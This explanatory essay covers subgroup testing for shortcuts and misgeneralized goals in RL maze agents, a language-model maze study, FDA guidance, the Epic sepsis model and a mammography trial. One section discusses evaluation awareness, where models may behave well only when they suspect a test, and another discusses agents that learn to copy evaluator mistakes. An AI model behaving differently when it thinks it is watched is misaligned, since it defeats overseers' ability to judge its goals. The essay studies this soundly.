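An average over distinguishing levels can hide differences among them. For the maze with cheese in the corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues created 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese. They then drew a map for each agent, colouring each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

This is a subgroup analysis with 122 subgroups of one level each. Only the cheese moves, so a different wall layout can't explain why an agent does worse on one square than another, though some squares may be further away or harder to reach. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels generally succeeded over a larger part of the maze. Some maps also had blind spots, positions where an agent did badly although it had learned to find the cheese in most other places. A tester who knew only the average might have concluded that such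 an agent had learned the right goal.

The maps are less reliable as evidence about any particular square. Each comes from one wall layout and the first of eight agents trained the same way. The agent had 512 steps per square and up to 128 steps per attempt, so an agent that never found the cheese may have had only four attempts. With 122 squares, a few will probably look bad by chance. Repeating the test with other layouts and the other seven agents would show which blind spots are real.

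### Searching for situations with high regret

A map like this works when someone already suspects that the cheese's position matters. If nobody does, a program can search for situations where the agent does badly. The program shouldn't search for the lowest return, because it would find levels where walls block the way to the cheese and no agent could succeed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on such lowest-return levels, and the agents did not become competent in any kind of level.

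They searched for high regret instead:

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return

In an impossible level, the best possible return and the agent's return are both zero, so the regret is zero. If the cheese is easy to reach and the agent runs to the corner instead, the regret is high. Measuring the agent against the best possible return therefore corrects for difficulty. This correction is rarely possible with X-rays because nobody knows how well the best possible model would do on each image.

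In their training methods, a second program called the adversary chooses levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary should choose more levels where doing so causes high regret. They prove in their second theorem that an agent that comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. The guarantee assumes a perfect adversary and covers only levels the adversary could have chosen.

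The researchers tested two practical versions. One samples levels from the ordinary training mix and stores the ones with the highest estimated regret. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes, such as adding a wall, to levels it has used, and keeps the altered levels if their regret is high. With cheese in the corner, both versions worked when only 1% of the training mix was distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When ACCEL also had exact values for the best possible return, it worked well in all three environments even if only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

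A search can't keep a kind of level that it never encounters. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not move the cheese out of the corner, so it failed if the training mix had no distinguishing levels. When its changes could put the cheese anywhere, it found distinguishing levels even without any in the training mix. But someone still had to decide to let the search change the cheese's position.

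The search also depends on a good estimate of the best possible return. Calculating it exactly for keys and chests meant comparing 21,600 collection orders in every level, which is feasible only because the mazes are tiny. The practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. Suppose an agent could open three chests but spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. Its true regret is about 2, but if it now opens one chest every time, its estimated regret is 0. The adversary would then discard the level, even though it exposes the problem.

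When the adversary used estimated values in the keys and chests environment, it did not favour distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the estimates stayed too low because chests were so rare in these levels that the agents were unlikely to get a high return by chance.

The researchers used the search for training, but testers could run it on a finished agent to find kinds of situations missing from their test set. They would still need to measure the proxy return in those situations, because an agent that simply gets lost also has high regret. They would also need a reward function that is correct in unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is correct, but note that reward functions may be wrong in such cases.

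### When training and test situations fit two goals

Sometimes no available situation distinguishes between two goals. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviours are optimal for both in every situation available for training. They prove that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the second goal in new situations. The proof assumes that the second goal calls for very different behaviour outside the training situations, and that the training method may produce any agent that is optimal within them.

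One of their examples is an agent that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the training labels, which are all right because the code is simple enough to check. The agent could learn to give either the correct label or the label that the engineer would give. These goals differ only for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contain no such code.

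The proof is about training, but the definition also limits what testing can show. If the test situations come from the same source as the training situations, they contain no distinguishing cases, so splitting or enlarging the test set cannot reveal which goal an optimal agent is pursuing.

Adding harder code solves the problem only if someone knows the right answers. If the same engineer labels the code, the test will reward the agent for repeating the engineer's mistakes, much as a test set labelled with health costs rewards a model that predicts costs. Friedl and colleagues show that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will reproduce the evaluator's judgements. Testers could instead plant subtle faults in working code, so they know the answers without having to find the faults.

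The result doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the wrong goal, which may depend on which goal is easier to learn. It also assumes that agents behave optimally, while real agents make errors that might hint at their goals. And it doesn't cover training methods that select one capable agent over another, for example by examining the model's internal workings.

The definition is also strict, since a single training situation in which the two goals call for different behaviour makes the environment unambiguous. If such situations are rare, the agent has little incentive to learn the intended goal, and by the theorem on distinguishing levels, training may still produce the wrong one.

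### Language models and irrelevant keys

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in words, so testers know what it is supposed to do, but not whether something else in the situation also attracts it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model saw a maze drawn in text characters and had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

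The researchers first looked at how competence affected the results. The share of optimal moves fell as the mazes got larger and had more walls, so a comparison between easy and hard mazes would mostly have measured difficulty. To avoid this, they reflected, rotated or transposed each maze, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes keep the length of the shortest route the same. They found no significant difference in performance between the original and altered mazes. An agent that always headed for one corner, like the mice that had learned to ignore the cheese, should have done much worse in many of the altered mazes.

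The researchers then put a key in the maze. In one version the agent needed it to open a door, and in the others the key had no use.

| Maze | Agent took the key | Agent reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| The same two routes, no key | – | 75.5% |

In the maze with no door, the agent nearly always reached the goal, so nothing would have seemed wrong from the true return alone. The 17% figure for taking the useless key corresponds to the proxy return and shows that the key had some influence. Arghal and colleagues also report that 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves in this maze went towards the key. But fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal on average, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance.

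The maze with two routes is a clearer test of preference, because the agent loses nothing by taking the key. An agent with no preference would take it about half the time or less, so 67.3% in about 100 attempts is probably more than chance. But the agent might have favoured that route for another reason, such as a habit of moving right before moving down. The researchers ran the same maze without a key but did not report how often the agent took that route, which would have shown whether the key was the reason. The difference in success, 71.4% against 75.5%, could be due to chance.

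The key seems to be a mild distraction rather than a rival goal. This agent usually left the key alone when fetching it meant a detour, whereas the agent in CoinRun ran past the coin. The experiment tested one fairly small model in simple mazes, so it is more useful as a design for such tests than as evidence about language models in general.

### Splitting results by whether the model suspects a test

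Arghal and colleagues also note that a system with the wrong goals could behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals. Testers would therefore like to compare a model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. This comparison gets harder as models get better at recognising tests, because there are fewer cases in which they don't suspect one. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 950 of 1,000 cases. Only 50 are left for comparison, and if the model misbehaves in 4% of those, testers should expect to see two cases of misbehaviour.

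Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't reliably create the missing group. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still indicated that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time. The groups may also differ in other ways, since a contrived scenario can both make the model suspicious and change what it does.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But the blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, with little indication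 of how the behaviour changed. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is therefore weak evidence about its goals. Bad behaviour is more informative, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* to treat it as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

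## Subgroup testing in regulatory review and in systems already in use

Developers can run most of the tests described so far before anyone uses a model, but they may have little reason to do so unless someone asks. For medical AI sold in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask, because it reviews many devices before they go on sale.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes the evidence the agency would like to see from manufacturers. The FDA issued it as a draft in January 2025 and had not finalized it by October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing it is now one of the agency's top priorities for the coming 12 months. An earlier FDA agenda had placed it on the lower-priority B-list. The final version will still contain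 only nonbinding recommendations, so manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA has finalized one related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), but it deals with planned changes to a model.

The draft includes a list of subgroups that manufacturers should generally analyse, and an invented example of a finished submission. The table compares both with the kinds of variable that have exposed shortcuts in research:

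| Kind of variable | In the FDA's list | Analysed in the FDA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Sex, age, race, ethnicity | Age, race |
| Disease subtype | "Disease variables" | No |
| Treatment | Not named | No |
| Site and equipment | Clinical site, equipment such as camera brand | Hospital, recording device |
| Artefact | Not named | No |
| Conditions of use | User's skill, device settings | No |

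The list covers more than demographics, and a manufacturer who followed it would probably have caught a model that sorts patients by hospital or scanner. The manufacturer might still not have compared patients with and without a chest drain. Drains fall under the list's last item, "other relevant confounding factors", but manufacturers would have to think of drains on their own.

The FDA warns that a model can learn a shortcut if all the diseased cases come from one instrument, or if photographs of melanoma include a ruler. It adds that such associations are especially hard to spot when the test data share them. Its main remedy is to test at clinical sites that supplied no training data, and it suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. This should expose shortcuts specific to one hospital, but it helps less with ones as widespread as chest drains.

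The FDA recommends that manufacturers fix their subgroups and analysis plan in advance, and account for multiple comparisons and repeated measurements of the same patient. But subgroups need adequate statistical power only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them. Otherwise, a "reasonable" number of patients is enough. Requiring 80% power in every subgroup would make many studies impractically large, but without it, a submission can follow the recommendations and still miss large performance gaps between subgroups.

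The FDA also warns about the cases a device refuses to analyse, a subgroup that is easy to overlook. Many devices reject poor-quality images before the model sees them. The agency's example is two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease, one of which rejects more photographs. That app will probably seem more accurate, because some of the photographs it rejects are difficult to classify rather than poor in quality. Suppose it receives 100 photographs of diseased skin, rejects 20 and recognises 76 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 95% if one ignores the rejected photographs and 76% if one counts them all as missed. The FDA recommends reporting how many cases the device rejects and calculating this worst case.

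### The FDA's own example

The invented submission is for software that screens for "Disease X" using electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The manufacturer has tested it on 25,000 patients from five health systems, 20% of whom have the disease. Sensitivity is 84% overall and between 81% and 86% in every subgroup. The example's omissions matter because real manufacturers may well use it as a template.

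In the FDA's example, the smallest racial group makes up 0.3% of the patients, or about 75 people. If 20% of them have the disease, the model's sensitivity for that group is estimated from only 15 patients. A model that found 13 of the 15 would have a 95% confidence interval from 62% to 96%. The FDA tells manufacturers to report confidence intervals for every subgroup, and its example has blank spaces for them, so a careful reader of a real submission would see how imprecise such an estimate is.

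For each subgroup, the example gives the sensitivity and the share of flagged patients who have the disease, but not the specificity. Among patients with chest drains, the hypothetical model that detects only drains would score 100% and 95% on these two measures, even though its specificity would be zero. The failure would show up only among patients without drains.

The example study also excludes patients with pacemakers. The summary discloses this, but the statement of whom the software is for doesn't mention it. Neither the reported results nor any later subgroup analysis of the same data can show how the model performs on these patients.

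Finally, the example compares the new device with an older one already on the market, using only overall figures. For the new device, it uses the 87% sensitivity from the development data instead of the 84% measured in the five health systems. Both are above the older device's 82%, but a new device could have higher overall sensitivity than an old one and still be worse for some patients.

### What becomes public

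A hospital choosing between products can't read a manufacturer's full submission, but the FDA publishes a summary for most devices. The draft lists what manufacturers should put in the summary, including the size and source of the datasets and the patients' demographics. Performance by subgroup is not on this list, although the invented summary includes it. A manufacturer could therefore follow the list and give the subgroup results only to the FDA.

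Many devices also predate the draft. Trafton reports that the FDA had approved 882 AI-enabled devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology.

Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues reviewed 173 papers, analysed 37 of them in detail, and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. They were looking for methods of detecting or correcting shortcuts, so their sample is probably not representative of imaging studies and, if anything, should contain an unusually large share of papers that test for shortcuts. Their conclusion is plausible, but it is not an estimate of how often developers run such tests, and it does not cover tests that companies keep private.

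### A sepsis model tested before doctors acted

The Epic Sepsis Model shows that a revealing subgroup analysis can come years after hospitals start using a system. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model, sold by the medical-records company Epic, is among the most widely used of its kind in US hospitals. Every 20 minutes, it uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100.

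The record also contains doctors' orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics or a blood culture well before the patient meets the formal criteria. A model can then predict sepsis accurately from those orders, but the prediction is of little use to a doctor who already suspects it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They divided each patient's scores by time instead of dividing the patients into groups. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and measurements of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients, as signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least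 one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last two columns use the hospital's own alert threshold, a score of 6. Before doctors had acted, the model flagged only one in five of the patients who later developed sepsis, and it ranked patients no better than guessing would.

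Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from the difficulty of predicting earlier, when the record contains less information, rather than from the model's reliance on doctors' orders. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop might have happened without any reliance on orders. They also grouped the sepsis cases by the number of orders in the record, and the Epic model did worse before treatment in every group.

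The scoring method may also exaggerate the poor result. It used only each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, enough time for about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, enough for more than 250. The highest of 250 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 15 even if the patients are equally ill. This might explain how the AUC could fall below 0.5, although treatment orders would also have shortened the scoring period for some patients without sepsis. The method matches how the alerts work, since an alert goes off the first time a score reaches the threshold.

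These objections make it less certain how far the model depends on doctors' suspicions. They do much less to justify using it as an early warning, because a model that misses 80% of cases before treatment is not much help, whatever the cause.

### Whether anyone could have made the split earlier

The analysis needed only the model's scores, the times of orders and the times when patients met the criteria. Hospitals record orders routinely, so nobody had to label anything by hand. Kamran and colleagues think the model's inputs included antibiotics. If so, Epic probably had at least some of the necessary times in its development data.

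A hospital could also have run the model silently, storing its scores without showing them to doctors. The Michigan hospital had about 140 sepsis cases a month, enough that the 95% interval for an AUC near 0.5 extends only about 0.05 in each direction. One month would therefore have been enough to reveal a failure this large, though a small hospital would need longer. Once a model is in use, its alerts may affect how soon doctors order treatment, which makes the model harder to study. Silent testing also avoids this problem.

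The idea of splitting the scores at the start of treatment seems to have been missing. Earlier evaluations had used the moment when a patient met the criteria for sepsis as the cut-off. That cut-off tests how well the model predicts the label, not whether it can inform the doctor's decision, though it seems a natural choice for a model that is supposed to predict sepsis. Tjandra, one of the study's researchers, makes this point in Smith's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*.

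The label used to train a sepsis model may itself come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition that many models use as their training label. A model that predicted this label perfectly four hours ahead would still be three hours later than the clinicians' average recommendation. The survey covered only eight cases, and clinicians answering a survey may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. But if the finding holds, some sepsis models were trained on the wrong label, as the health-cost algorithm was, and may also have learned a shortcut.

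### Testing again at each hospital

A model that passes review can still fail at a hospital with different patients or equipment. Trafton quotes a researcher who, with colleagues, found that performance gaps reappeared at new hospitals, and who advises anyone adopting an outside model to evaluate it thoroughly on their own data. In the FDA's hypothetical example, each hospital tries the software for a month before full use, and the software recalculates its own performance every six months.

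Neither step is standard. The FDA generally doesn't require a plan to monitor performance after release for devices that reach the market by showing equivalence to an existing device. Local tests will also have fewer cases than the manufacturer's study, so they can detect a large drop in performance, like the sepsis model's, more easily than a modest gap in a small subgroup.

### A randomized trial of breast screening

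A large prospective trial avoids several of these problems. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI, with 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the other (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software was used to decide whether one or two radiologists read each one and to help them find suspicious areas.

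The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's criterion for being no worse, which allowed up to 20% more interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (*p* = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

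The trial also reports sensitivity by age, breast density and type of cancer, all planned as secondary outcomes. The improvement was consistent across ages and densities. It appeared for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. For women with extremely dense breasts, in whom tumours are hard to see, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without.

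In the AI group, sensitivity was about 9 points lower for women with extremely dense breasts than overall. In the group without AI, the gap was about 14 points. Dense breasts are harder to read with or without AI, and the software doesn't seem to have made the gap worse. A subgroup analysis without this control group might have led one to suspect the software.

Even so, the trial can't measure the benefit precisely in small subgroups. The published rates imply only about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. If a tenth of these cancers were in extremely dense breasts, the 95% interval for the 11-point improvement would run from roughly 10 points worse with AI to 32 points better.

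The difference between 420 and 355 cancers also makes the overall sensitivity harder to interpret. Randomization should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so some of the additional cancers found with AI might otherwise have appeared after the follow-up period, or never. Finding them raises the sensitivity even if it prevents few interval cancers. The trial's results don't yet show how much of the additional detection helps patients and how much only finds harmless tumours.

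Randomization, unlike a split of existing data, should make the two groups alike in every respect, including characteristics that nobody recorded. A difference between them larger than chance would produce must therefore come from how the mammograms were read. This inference holds whether the software detects tumours or partly relies on a proxy.

For the same reason, the trial gives little evidence about what the software relies on. Radiologists may have corrected many of its mistakes, and any proxy that works in Swedish screening would have worked throughout the trial. None of the three planned splits was by mammography machine, although Tsue and colleagues found signs of a shortcut in a different cancer model when they split results that way. A clinic with other machines or patients would still have to run its own tests of the software.
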